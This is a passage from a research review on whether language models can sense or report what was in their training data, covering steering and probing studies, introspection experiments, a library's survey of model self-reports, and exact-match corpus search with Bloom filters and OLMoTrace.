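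On questions the model had got wrong, steering with a push slightly smaller than the normal size of the activations made 97% of answers start with refusal wording, but only 30% were refusals. The rest went on to answer the question. A strong push in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the answer opens and has little to do with whether the model has the fact.

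He argues that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and refuses only as an exception, the reverse of Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like those two. Of the questions about events after its cutoff that it didn't answer correctly, it refused 97.5%. The difference probably comes from training done after the initial text prediction stage. Some models may have no internal check for unfamiliar questions, so a user can't assume that an answer without a warning has passed one.

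Kazei's failure to find a confabulation marker is limited evidence that none exists, because he searched one dictionary at one layer, and that dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the activations. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, report that a small number of features account for most of the difference between false and factual outputs in Gemma-2-9B. However, they select the top 100 of 131,072 features by how much each one favours the wrong answer's token over the right one. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a feature that represents Sydney would rank highly. That would be an ordinary topic feature, much like the ones Kazei found, and it wouldn't warn of wrong answers in general.

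A feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in an earlier Gemma model is a better candidate for a general warning. Measured just before the answer, it separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732, and in ordinary text it is active on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed. Kazei also found a much larger correctness signal in Llama 3.2 3B than in Qwen3-1.7B. On a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, activations beat the best question-only classifier by 24.9 percentage points for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen. So some models seem to carry information about whether they will be right. According to its subtitle, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that internal states mainly reflect recall of knowledge and not truthfulness. If so, a model that had learned a popular misconception might show the signs of recall while giving a false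 answer.

### Probing layers for membership

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, tested whether a particular text was in the training corpus, which none of the experiments above did. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, on texts labelled as members or non-members of the corpus. They then tested whether the probes could classify other texts.

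The best result was an AUROC of 0.78 on WikiMIA-2024-Hard, at about layer 20 of Qwen2-7B. This benchmark, from Hallinan and colleagues, contains old and recent versions of the same articles. A refined version of Min-K% scored 0.506 on it. One explanation is that the middle layers contain membership information that barely reaches the output.

The other explanation is that the probe learned to tell old text from new, since this benchmark still splits its texts by date. The probe scored well above a blind baseline that used word counts and other surface statistics, which favours the first explanation. But a model's activations represent what a text is about far better than word counts do, so a probe could pick up clues to a text's age that the baseline misses. Running the same test on a model whose training corpus contained both versions of each article, or neither, would help check this. If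 the AUROC stayed near 0.78, that score could not be due to membership.

Dai and colleagues also tested Tulu3, an open model whose post-training data is public. Developers use such data after the initial training to teach a model to follow instructions. The test compared texts in the data with held-out texts, without relying on a date cutoff. The AUROC near the end of the model was 0.553 for one collection and 0.605 for another. These figures are more trustworthy than those from the date-based comparison, and they are about as low as most results from output probabilities.

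A probe can miss signs of training that the loss reveals. When the researchers fine-tuned another model on a small set of competition mathematics problems, a test based on the loss identified the members with an AUROC of 0.61. Probes on the activations scored between 0.30 and 0.55, no better than before the fine-tuning. The sample was only 64 problems, so the probes' low scores may be due more to the difficulty of training on so few examples than to the model.

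### Decodable and used information

Because a yes-or-no probe is so crude, Dai and colleagues also measured how much each layer reveals about the next token of a text. They distinguish information that an outside classifier can decode from a layer from information that the model's own output step can use. Averaged over tokens, the two scores for layer ℓ are

$$D(\ell)=\overline{L_{\text{null}}-L_{\text{probe}}^{(\ell)}},\qquad U(\ell)=\overline{L_{\text{null}}-L_{\text{lens}}^{(\ell)}}$$

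where each L is the negative log-probability of the correct next token. L_null comes from guessing with only the overall frequency of each token, and L_probe from a linear probe trained on that layer. L_lens comes from applying the model's final output step directly to the layer, as if the remaining layers didn't exist.

Suppose the next token is "residents". Its overall frequency gives it a probability of 0.001, the probe gives it 0.1 and the output step gives it 0.01. The decodable information is then 4.6 nats (natural-log units) and the used information is 2.3 nats. Half of what the probe can recover from this layer isn't yet in a form the output step can use.

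Because neither score measures membership, Dai and colleagues trained a model further on some texts and compared how much the scores changed for members and non-members. Ordinary fine-tuning raised both scores for members relative to non-members, and more passes over the data increased the difference. They also examined an attack that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for its outputs, to train the model to reconstruct candidate texts. The attack generally reduced the information the model used, but less so for members. By the final layer, members had an advantage of up to 0.20 nats in used information, with no comparable change in decodable information. A trace can therefore become more or less visible in the output while the amount of information in the activations stays about the same.

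Training can also leave almost no trace in a text's probability. Dai and colleagues trained a model on 64 mathematics problems using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers and never used the written solutions. Afterwards, the loss on those solutions identified the trained problems with an AUROC of 0.494, about chance, compared with 0.908 after two passes of ordinary fine-tuning. The model's accuracy still rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the problems it had trained on, while falling from 13.2% to 8.8% on held-out ones. The experiment was small and the confidence interval for the gap is wide, but the result suggests that a model can train on a problem without this showing in how well it predicts the solution.

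### Names, methods and combinations

The best-supported recognition signal is for named people, places and works, and it depends partly on how much text about them is in the training corpus. PLLuM's developers made its models by training existing ones further on Polish text. The extra training raised the average correlation between Brzezinka's familiarity scores and the page views of Polish names from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. Each model's design stayed the same, so this is fairly good evidence that more exposure to Polish text made the signal more graded. There is much weaker evidence that models have a signal for whether an individual text was in the training data.

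It's less clear whether a similar signal exists for whole domains. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) predicts how often terms occur in a model's training data, and how often pairs such as "John Lennon" and "The Beatles" occur together. It bases these predictions on how well a linear formula captures the relation between the two terms in the model's activations. These measurements contain information about frequency that the model's probabilities alone do not, and a predictor fitted to one model also works on another. The paper suggests that the same approach could reveal whether a model had trained on a particular domain, such as Java code. This proposed use depends on the method generalising, and it would measure the model's overall coverage of a domain rather than assess a particular query.

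Methods and combinations of familiar parts are harder still. The unknown-entity feature is active on "Turquoise Submarine", a new combination of ordinary words, but a song title is a fixed string to which a model can attach facts, and changing one word breaks the connection. A research design usually has no such string. The water-use researcher could describe her experiment in many ways, and there is no single token at which the model would have to recognise the design or fail to. If she gave the design an invented name, an unknown-entity feature might respond to the name rather than to the design itself.

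A direct test would need pairs of similarly worded experimental designs, one whose results the model can report and one that is new. Researchers could then look for a feature that separates the two kinds across several fields, and check that it beats a classifier that uses only the descriptions. They would also have to avoid comparing old designs with recent ones, which was the problem with WikiMIA.

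Until somebody finds such a feature, the existing signals could easily mislead the water-use researcher. A model like Claude 3.5 Haiku may be more likely to answer if her question mentions a famous psychologist, even though it has no facts about her experiment. If she says the experiment will take place in 2027, a model like Qwen3-1.7B may refuse because of the year. She could delete the year and get a confident forecast, though the design would be just as new.

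## Asking the model whether it has seen something

Most users can't see a model's token probabilities or activations, but they can ask it whether it has seen something before. The model can't consult its training corpus to answer, but its answer could still be informative if past exposure affects what it says. This is hard to test on commercial models because nobody outside the companies can compare the answers with the training data.

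### A library's survey of its own books

Source Library's *Did the AI Read This?* (2026) attempts to ask the question at scale. Source Library runs a digital collection of pre-modern and multilingual books and wanted to know how many of them were new to leading models. It randomly sampled 1,000 of the 16,871 books for which it had machine-readable text and estimated the probability that each work had reached the models' training data in some form. This is closer to measuring coverage than membership, because it includes works that reached the training data through a translation, a modern edition or a Wikipedia summary.

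The estimate starts from Source Library's earlier searches of twelve library catalogues for translations of its books. Source Library turned the results into a prior, a probability assigned before asking any model. The prior is low for an untranslated alchemical treatise and high for a classical author with several English editions.

Source Library then questioned two models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, about 28 books at a time. It asked the model to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether it had encountered each book in its training data, and told it to distinguish knowing of a book from having seen its text. It also asked for a sentence from the book's opening in the original language, or "unknown".

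Haiku usually answered "no" for books that the library knew to be obscure, and "unsure" when it didn't know. Gemini answered "yes" to almost everything and invented text to match. When asked for the opening of a rare 1621 Latin treatise by Cornelius Drebbel, Haiku replied that it didn't know, while Gemini produced 680 characters of plausible Latin that are not how the book begins.

Source Library combined these answers with the prior. As with a positive result on a membership test, a "yes" means little if the model gives it almost as often for works outside its training data. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the prior for a book is 10%. If a model says "yes" to 95% of works in its training data and 90% of works outside it, a "yes" raises the estimate only to 10.5%. If the rates are 60% and 10%, a "yes" raises it to 40%. Source Library therefore gave Haiku's answers much more weight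 than Gemini's.

The calculation put 43% of the sampled books below a probability of 0.10, which Source Library calls confidently new to the models, and 21% above 0.90. Most of this result came from the catalogues, since the prior alone agreed with the full detector on 88% of books. Because the prior is an input to the detector, their agreement doesn't independently confirm either one. The two models' answers changed the classification of roughly one book in eight, and the survey doesn't establish whether those changes were improvements.

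Source Library's test has no ground truth, because neither Anthropic nor Google has published its training corpus. The page, which Source Library labels an AI-assisted research note, is also slightly careless. It gives the cost per book as a hundredth of a cent in one place and thirty hundredths in another. Its most interesting finding is that Haiku reliably answers "no" for obscure books, but this shows only that Haiku's answers match the library's view of which books are obscure. A model that guessed from the title and date would produce the same match.

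Source Library ran one check of whether recognising a work goes with having seen the library's own file. It took ten books that the detector had classified as in the training data and ten classified as absent, gave a model 80 characters of each scanned text, and asked it to continue. It scored each continuation against the next 300 characters using ROUGE-L, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The average was 0.099 for the books classified as in the training data and 0.084 for the others. So the model could not reproduce the library's text even for works it recognised.

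Source Library concludes that its method detects recognition of a work, not exposure to a particular file. That limit is sensible, but the low scores don't show that the files were absent from training. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that failing to extract a text is not evidence that the model never trained on it, because models don't memorise all their training data and no procedure extracts everything they do memorise. Errors in machine-read text from old books would also make an exact continuation harder.

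### Questioning a model about a person

One can also ask a model about a subject and look at how it answers, rather than asking whether it has seen the subject before. Zhu and Yang (2026) do this in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, using techniques borrowed from police interviewing. They give the model a name and a list of clues, such as places and other people connected with that name, and ask who the person is.

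Zhu and Yang then ask again. Depending on the strategy, they shuffle the clues, use a different selection of them, add them one at a time, swap in a false one, or vary how randomly the model picks its words. A program turns the answers into embeddings and measures how similar they are. Zhu and Yang expect the answers to keep returning to the same facts if the model has learned about the person, and to be scattered if it hasn't.

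The main tests used OpenLLaMA-7B, an open model with a public training corpus, on 1,000 real people from Wikipedia articles in the corpus and 1,000 invented ones. Shuffling the clues gave the best AUROC, 0.970, compared with 0.800 for the strongest existing method adapted to the task. But when the threshold was strict enough that the shuffling method wrongly accepted only 1% of invented people, it recognised only 26.5% of the real ones. For organisations, the best AUROC was 0.892.

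The invented people make these results difficult to interpret. For each one, Zhu and Yang joined half of one real name to half of another and added 20 clues from 20 unrelated articles. For a real person, all the clues came from one article. Suppose the clues for an unfamiliar name are Leeds, a Yorkshire cricket club and a Test match at Lord's. A model with no training data about this person could still answer "an English cricketer" every time. If the clues were Leeds, an eighteenth-century treaty and a Brazilian airline, its answers would probably vary.

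The experiment may therefore measure whether the clues belong together. Zhu and Yang also tested the larger Qwen2.5-72B, and some of its responses described the clues for an invented person as looking like a random assortment. Performance also rose as they added clues, up to about 20 for people. They suggest that more clues bring out more of what the model has learned, but a longer list also makes it easier to tell a coherent set from a random one. A fairer comparison would use real people who don't appear in the training corpus, with each person's clues taken from a single biography.

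### Rating problems for novelty

In a small, informal test in 2026, nine models rated the novelty of 13 problems from 1 to 100, ten times each. The test's designers had invented variations on familiar games that leading models played badly, even though the models would confidently describe an optimal strategy. The designers wanted to know whether the models could still tell that the games were new. Three of the problems were the designers' own puzzles, including a variation on Battleship. Five were easy, such as counting the r's in "strawberry", and five were graduate-level science questions from a published benchmark. The models generally rated the new puzzles as somewhat more novel than the rest.

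The prompt used one scale for both interest and novelty, from 1 (mundane and boring) to 100 (extremely interesting and novel). The iron content of a distant planet could be new but dull, and the prompt included no instructions for scoring such a case. A model could also give a puzzle 70 because it sounded fun. The designers acknowledge that they mixed the two qualities.

Models were also asked how far each problem lay from all existing human knowledge, which isn't the same as their own training data. To rate the Battleship variation as new, a model only has to know the usual rules and notice that the variation's rules differ. The test is mild evidence that models have this useful ability, even when their answers to the problem show no hesitation, but it isn't evidence that they can sense what they trained on.

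### Privileged access or a good guess

A model could accurately report its exposure to an item in two ways. It could have privileged access, meaning that its answer depends on an internal signal, perhaps one like the known-entity features that respond to familiar names. Or it could infer the answer from the item itself, as a historian might guess that few websites discuss an alchemical treatise from 1621.

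A model could often guess correctly whether it has seen an old book. It would guess wrong about an obscure pamphlet that had been copied all over the web, or a new experiment that sounds ordinary. Users would most want an accurate answer in cases like these.

Kazei's comparison with question-only classifiers showed the same problem in predicting whether a model will answer correctly. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, also find that existing methods for predicting errors rely heavily on the question. If a model is good at science and bad at history, the subject alone predicts many of its errors. A similar comparison would be useful for a model's answers about past exposure, since a book's title, date and language could account for much of their accuracy.

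A model's judgement of its own abilities can also change with the wording of a problem. Kale and Nadadur (2025, *Mirage of Mastery*) asked four models to write science and technology problems they were sure they could solve. They then replaced technical terms, translated the instructions and changed the numbers by about 15%. The models judged 46% to 79% of the altered problems infeasible. Kale and Nadadur attribute this to memorisation, but they didn't measure it. They also used another model to replace the terms and spot-checked only a tenth of the results, so some of the altered problems may have been unsolvable.

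The best-known early evidence for privileged access came from Binder and colleagues in 2024. They fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour, such as the second character of its response to a prompt. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it did this more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. But the two models may have differed in many ways, so the second could have been worse at the task for reasons unrelated to introspection.

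Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a stricter comparison. They gave 21 open models pairs of similar sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair they measured which sentence the model gave a higher probability (its direct preference) and which it chose when asked (its stated preference). If model A has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model B:

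$$r(\Delta\text{Meta}_A,\Delta\text{Direct}_A)>r(\Delta\text{Meta}_A,\Delta\text{Direct}_B)$$

where r is the correlation across sentence pairs, ΔMeta is the strength of the stated preference and ΔDirect is the difference in log-probability. Some of the models were near-twins that differed only in their random starting point. A model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than its twin's.

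Most of the models judged grammar accurately by either method, so misunderstanding the question can't fully explain the result. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping that a model can report how familiar a text is, because membership tests start from the same probabilities. Still, a model that can't report small differences in probability between sentences might be able to identify a famous book as familiar.

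*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to the idea that models can access their own internal states. In its concept injection tests, researchers steer a model towards a concept and ask whether it notices anything unusual. When they injected the pattern for writing in capitals, a model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept". But the ability is "highly unreliable", and most attempts fail.

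*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how this detection works in Gemma3-27B. One set of features responds to the injection and suppresses another set that otherwise makes the model answer "no". The base model lacks this circuit and reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. The chat version never raised a false alarm in the standard test, but it missed most injections. Removing the direction associated with refusals increased detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Training after the text-prediction stage can therefore greatly change how readily a model reports something. The contrast between Haiku and Gemini may have a similar cause, but nobody has tested that.

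Even when a model correctly reports that something is unusual, it may misidentify what it is. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time. If unfamiliar queries produce a similar signal, a model might correctly report that something about the water-use experiment is odd but make up the reason.

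Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether detecting an injection is introspection. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but included a statement in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B, which had detected real injections well, often reported these as injections too. It did little better than chance when choosing between a change to the text, a change to its activations and no change, so it may have been detecting anything unusual.

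Singh and his co-authors also re-examined an experiment in which models predicted whether their activations favoured a stored fact or a contradictory claim in the prompt. A simple classifier that saw only representations of the names from before the model's first layer did about as well as the model or better. On one version with Llama 3 70B, the classifier was right 50% of the time and the model 46%. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 42%. They suspect that the classifier picked up on how common the names were. That would be a serious problem for a test of past exposure, because a name's frequency is easy to mistake for the model's memory of it.

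None of these experiments involved asking models what they had trained on. The results make it seem possible in principle that a model has privileged access to what it saw in training, but they give users no reason to assume that it does.

### A control with two models

To separate access from guessing, researchers need an item that is familiar to one model and new to another. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) applies this idea to membership tests. It compares two families of open models with public training data, finds sentences that appear more often in one family's data, and checks whether that family predicts them better than the other does. Comparing the same sentence across models controls for differences between sentences, such as date and style.

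One could adapt this to self-reports by training two models, A and B, in the same way except for two groups of books. Group X would go into A's corpus only and group Y into B's only, with books assigned at random and related material, such as reviews and translations, kept out of both. Researchers would then ask both models about every book. If p_A(X) is the share of group X that A claims to have seen, the effect of exposure is

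$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(p_A(X)-p_B(X))+(p_B(Y)-p_A(Y))\bigr]$$

Suppose A answers "yes" for 50% of group X and 40% of group Y, while B answers "yes" for 60% of X and 70% of Y. B's greater tendency to answer "yes" for both groups cancels out, leaving E at 10 percentage points. If the answers depended only on how obscure each title sounds, E would be close to zero. Source Library couldn't make this comparison in its survey because it did not know which books either model had trained on.

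A positive result would show that exposure affects the answer, but not that the model inspects its memory. The model might instead try to recall a book's plot and say "yes" if it produces one. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues) counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. This distinction matters for the theory, but a user who wants to know whether a book is in the training data could rely on either process if it worked.

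### What a model can truthfully answer

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company wants its models to behave and plays a role in training them. Anthropic wants Claude to admit uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". By that standard, "No, this is completely new to me" can be as bad an answer as a false "yes". Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match these ideals.

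For the water-use experiment, a reply that stays within the evidence might be:

> I can't check because I don't have access to my training texts. I can describe studies that told households how their water or energy use compared with their neighbours', so the general subject is familiar. I can't recall one that sent the comparison on randomly chosen days, but I might still have trained on one. Any studies I name are worth checking. If I predict your result, I'll be extrapolating from similar experiments, and I don't know how well that works for yours.

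The reply reports what the model can and can't produce, which the researcher can test, and doesn't claim that the model remembers reading anything. She should follow its advice to check the sources, because models often invent references. A similar reply about Drebbel's treatise would say that the model couldn't reliably quote the opening, and it would leave out the Latin. A model with a search tool could also report what it found, as long as it didn't present a search result as a memory of its training.

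A developer could train a model to give much the same reply to every query. The reply would nearly always be true, but a researcher would learn nothing from it about her experiment. What the model claims to recall is useful to her only if it changes with the query. She can test this by asking the same question about a famous study and about one she has just made up. If the model claims to recall both, she has no reason to trust what it says about her experiment.

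## Looking up exact text in the training corpus

A model's probabilities, activations and answers are indirect evidence of what was in its training corpus. Someone who has the corpus can search it directly. Reading through terabytes of text for every question would take too long, so StarCoder's membership checker (2023) and OLMoTrace (2025) search a record that their developers prepare in advance and keep outside the model. Both look only for exact matches.

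### A compressed record of StarCoder's code

StarCoder is a 15.5-billion-parameter model that writes code. BigCode, an open scientific collaboration, trained it on The Stack, a public collection of code whose licences permit reuse. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that checks whether a piece of code was in the training data, which helps programmers avoid copying someone's work without credit. The tool uses a method that *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) proposed for documenting training corpora.

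The method uses a Bloom filter, which consists of a long row of bits, all initially 0, and several hash functions. A hash function turns a string into a number that looks random but is always the same for that string. To store a string, the program runs it through each hash function and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1. To check a string, it computes the positions again and reads those bits. If any bit is 0, the string was never stored. If all are 1, the string was probably stored, but other strings may have set the same bits.

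The chance of such a false hit depends on how full the filter is. Suppose a filter has m bits and k hash functions, and holds n strings. Each of the kn attempts to set a bit misses any particular bit with probability 1 − 1/m, so that bit is still 0 at the end with probability of about e^(−kn/m). A false hit requires k bits that are all 1:

$$p\approx\left(1-e^{-kn/m}\right)^{k}$$

With 10 bits per string and 7 hash functions, about half the bits are 1 and the false-hit rate p is about 0.8%. Twenty independent lookups of strings that aren't in the filter then have about a 15% chance of producing at least one false hit. Marone and Van Durme used about 14 bits per string, which lowers p to about 0.1%.

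The filter holds no text, so it is small. StarCoder's takes up 26 GB, about 3% of the size of the training data. But the filter can't show where a match came from. Li and colleagues built the checker into an extension for the code editor VS Code as a quick first pass. The extension highlights generated code that overlaps with the training data, and the programmer can then use a slower search index to find the original file and its licence.

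### Matches that fall between stored strings

To save space, the program that builds the filter cuts each file into consecutive blocks of 50 characters and stores only those blocks. A lookup tries every 50-character stretch of the query, moving one character at a time.

With blocks of four characters, the same scheme can miss text that is in the corpus. The word "households" becomes "hous", "ehol" and a block that starts with "ds". A search for "useh" finds nothing because those letters straddle two blocks, while a search for "usehold" succeeds because it contains the whole of "ehol". In general, a query needs at least 2w − 1 characters to guarantee that it contains a complete block of width w, which is 99 characters for blocks of 50.

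Below that length, success depends on where the blocks happen to begin. Marone and Van Durme calculate the expected number of complete blocks in a string of N characters as

$$E(N,w)=\frac{N-w+1}{w}$$

For strings of 50 to 99 characters, this is also the chance of finding a single copy. The water-use researcher might look up "texts about their neighbours' water use on randomly chosen days", which has 63 characters including spaces. If one document in the corpus contained that string, a filter of this kind would have a 28% chance of finding it. For a 50-character string, the chance would be 2%. Strings that occur in many files are easier to find because the blocks start at different points in each copy.

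Long queries have the opposite problem because they involve many lookups. A 1,000-character description of the experiment contains 951 stretches of 50 characters. At a false-hit rate of 0.1%, there is about a 61% chance that at least one of them matches by accident. Marone and Van Durme therefore look for chains, which are hits exactly 50 characters apart, as consecutive blocks of the same document would produce. The chance that the description produces two accidental hits with that spacing is only about 0.1%.

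A test of this method looked up about 5,500 words in the Pile, the public corpus behind the Pythia models. Half the words came from the Pile and half from newspaper articles published after it was created. A text counted as present if its longest chain covered more than 90% of it, and this rule classified every text correctly. The test was small and the two groups were easy to separate, but membership tests based on probabilities have never been nearly this accurate on matched texts.

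### How OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens

OLMoTrace is a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes the training data for its OLMo models. After a model answers, a user can click a button to highlight phrases in the answer that also occur in the training data, and read the documents that contain them. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first system to do this in real time for a corpus of several trillion tokens. For the largest model covered at launch, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

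The search engine behind it, infini-gram, uses a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of a text. The engine's builders sort all the suffixes alphabetically and store their starting positions in that order. For a corpus that consists only of the sentence "water use falls when water bills rise", the sorted list is:

| Starting word | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 6 | bills rise |
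| 3 | falls when water bills rise |
| 7 | rise |
| 2 | use falls when water bills rise |
| 5 | water bills rise |
| 1 | water use falls when water bills rise |
| 4 | when water bills rise |

The two suffixes that begin with "water" are next to each other, so the engine can count a phrase's occurrences by finding the start and end of its block. To find the block, it looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. With 4.6 trillion entries, this takes only about 42 steps.

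When a phrase isn't in the corpus, the sorted list can still be used to find the longest opening part of it that is. "Water use rises" is missing, but it would belong between "water use falls..." and "when water...". The suffix that shares the most opening words with it must be one of those two neighbours, so the longest match is "water use". OLMoTrace runs this search from every token in the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. It also excludes matches that start or end partway through a word or run past the end of a sentence.

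That leaves too many phrases to display. OLMoTrace multiplies together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each phrase and keeps the phrases with the lowest products. The number of phrases it keeps is at most 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. A phrase of two tokens that each make up one in 100,000 tokens of the corpus scores 10⁻¹⁰, so it ranks ahead of a longer phrase of four more common tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus, which scores 10⁻⁸. OLMoTrace then fetches up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the answer.

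In tests on 98 conversations, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens. It needs no graphics processors, but it needs a lot of disk space. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) gives the size of a suffix array as about 7 bytes per token. At that rate, a suffix array for this corpus would take about 32 terabytes. Liu and colleagues used 40 terabytes of disks.

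They also rated the documents' relevance from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). With the final settings, GPT-4o gave the top document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. It rated 55% of the top five as relevant (a score of 2 or 3). On results from an earlier version, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with a human expert's.

OLMoTrace covered three models at its launch in April 2025. That November, Ai2 announced a new family of models in *Olmo 3*, promising "full traceability back to training data". OLMoTrace works with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3-Think. In October 2026 Ai2 listed Olmo Hybrid and Bolmo among its recent work. Tracing a new model completely requires an index of all its training data, so Ai2 has to update the index whenever the data changes.

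### Searching for the query before the model answers

OLMoTrace searches for phrases from the answer, and the user's prompt affects only the ranking of the documents. The search runs after the model has finished writing, so it can't change the answer. The matches also depend on how the model words its answer. Merrill and colleagues found that 93% of the 10-grams written by the largest Pythia model were absent from its training corpus under standard sampling. When they set the model to favour its most probable words, the figure fell to 71%. A change in sampling settings could therefore produce more matches even if the question was no more familiar.

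Searching for the query before the model starts to write avoids this problem. A 40-token query would take about half a second on Ai2's hardware, judging by the number of disk reads per token that Liu and colleagues give. A chatbot could then warn the user that it had found nothing similar, or fetch documents if the query's terms were rare in the corpus.

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) checked both lines in 16,899 pairs of buggy and corrected code against a filter for The Stack v2, a later version of the StarCoder corpus. They found neither line for 67% of the pairs. They then asked several models trained on that corpus to complete the code. The models reproduced the buggy line far more often than the correction, especially when the corpus contained only the buggy line.

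A programmer could use such a lookup as a warning, but the comparison doesn't prove that exposure caused the errors, because a model might produce commonly copied bugs anyway. The filter also adds some error. Al-Kaswan and colleagues padded short lines to 99 characters with surrounding code, so a hit is guaranteed to cover only about half the line, and that half may be identical in the buggy and corrected versions.

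The water-use researcher's phrase has ten words, so it is roughly a 10-gram. Parts of it, such as "on randomly chosen days", quite possibly occur in studies of diet or sleep. The whole phrase is probably absent, but that is weak evidence that her design is new. Merrill and colleagues also examined Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's creation, and 98% of the 10-grams in that text were absent from the Pile. Most of the text presumably dealt with subjects the Pile covers well. If an earlier paper in the corpus described the same design in different words, her search would very probably still find nothing.

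If the whole phrase did match, a suffix array would let her open the document and see whether it described the same experiment, a proposal for one, or something unrelated. A Bloom filter would only indicate that the words were probably in the corpus.

### Rewording, stock phrases and causes

Exact search misses paraphrases and translations, which require a search by meaning. It also returns misleading matches for stock phrases, which appear in many documents. Merrill and colleagues found that a Pythia model had reproduced a 64-token passage from a standard software licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Li and colleagues didn't try to filter out common snippets from StarCoder's checker, so it would flag a passage like this as readily as copied original work. Requiring long matches doesn't fully prevent the problem. In the newspaper articles that Marone and Van Durme tested, one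 genuine 50-character match was the name of a government body, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center.

Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, ran into this problem when he asked Olmo 3-Think for a conference biography of himself. The model falsely claimed that he had co-founded one AI company and worked at another. OLMoTrace highlighted phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", but none of the documents it displayed were related to him. Those matches don't show whether the corpus covers him. Searching for his name would have been a better test, which is another reason to look up the query instead of the answer.

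Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match, even a relevant one, as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true. In one of their examples, a model correctly calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the same calculation occurs in its training data. The model may have memorised the calculation or learned how to do such calculations in general. Asking it for similar results that don't occur in the corpus would help to show which.

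A match sometimes suggests a likely cause. Ai2's *Going beyond open data* describes a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model that gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the false date in examples from the model's later training. These examples are a plausible source of the error because they contain the same specific, false claim. Confirming this would require training the same model with and without them and comparing its answers. For its 32-billion-parameter model, Ai2 removed statements about cutoff dates from the later training data.

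Other methods try to measure causes directly. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that uses influence functions, which estimate how much a single training document shaped a model's answer to a particular question. These functions could identify an influential document that shares no phrases with the answer. Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for a corpus of trillions of tokens, so OLMoTrace looks for matching text instead.

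### Who publishes a searchable corpus

Outsiders can search a training corpus only if the developer publishes it or provides a search tool. Besides Ai2 and BigCode, developers that have published their training data include EleutherAI, which released the Pile and the Pythia models. Willison names Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as Olmo 3's main competitors among models with open data. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses the OLMo and Apertus models partly because their training data are known. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a small model, only on public datasets.

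Most language models don't have open training data. In October 2025, Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that only two of the 50 best models on a coding benchmark did, and both were versions of StarCoder2. The developers of the leading commercial models keep their corpora private.

Developers probably have several reasons for not publishing their training corpora. A corpus is expensive to assemble, and publishing it would help competitors and can expose a company to lawsuits and privacy complaints. Li and colleagues note that by 2023, GitHub's coding assistant faced a lawsuit over its training data, and Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT over its handling of personal information. Copyright law also remains unsettled. *Open and Shut*, a commentary on open models, objects that a developer may scan a printed book it has bought but would break the licence by using the e-book of the same text. Some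 material, such as Twitter posts, also came with restrictions on sharing it.

A Bloom filter would remove some of these obstacles. Marone and Van Durme point out that a company such as OpenAI could release one without publishing its exact training data. Storing only every fiftieth starting position also makes documents hard to reconstruct, since someone who had found one block would have to guess all 50 characters of the next. But authors could still use the filter to check whether a company had used their books, and a company that fears lawsuits probably wouldn't want to allow that.

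Open corpora also have gaps. *Open and Shut* notes that some of Ai2's training data includes text generated by other companies' models, including GPT-4. A search can find that text but can't trace it back to GPT-4's own training data.

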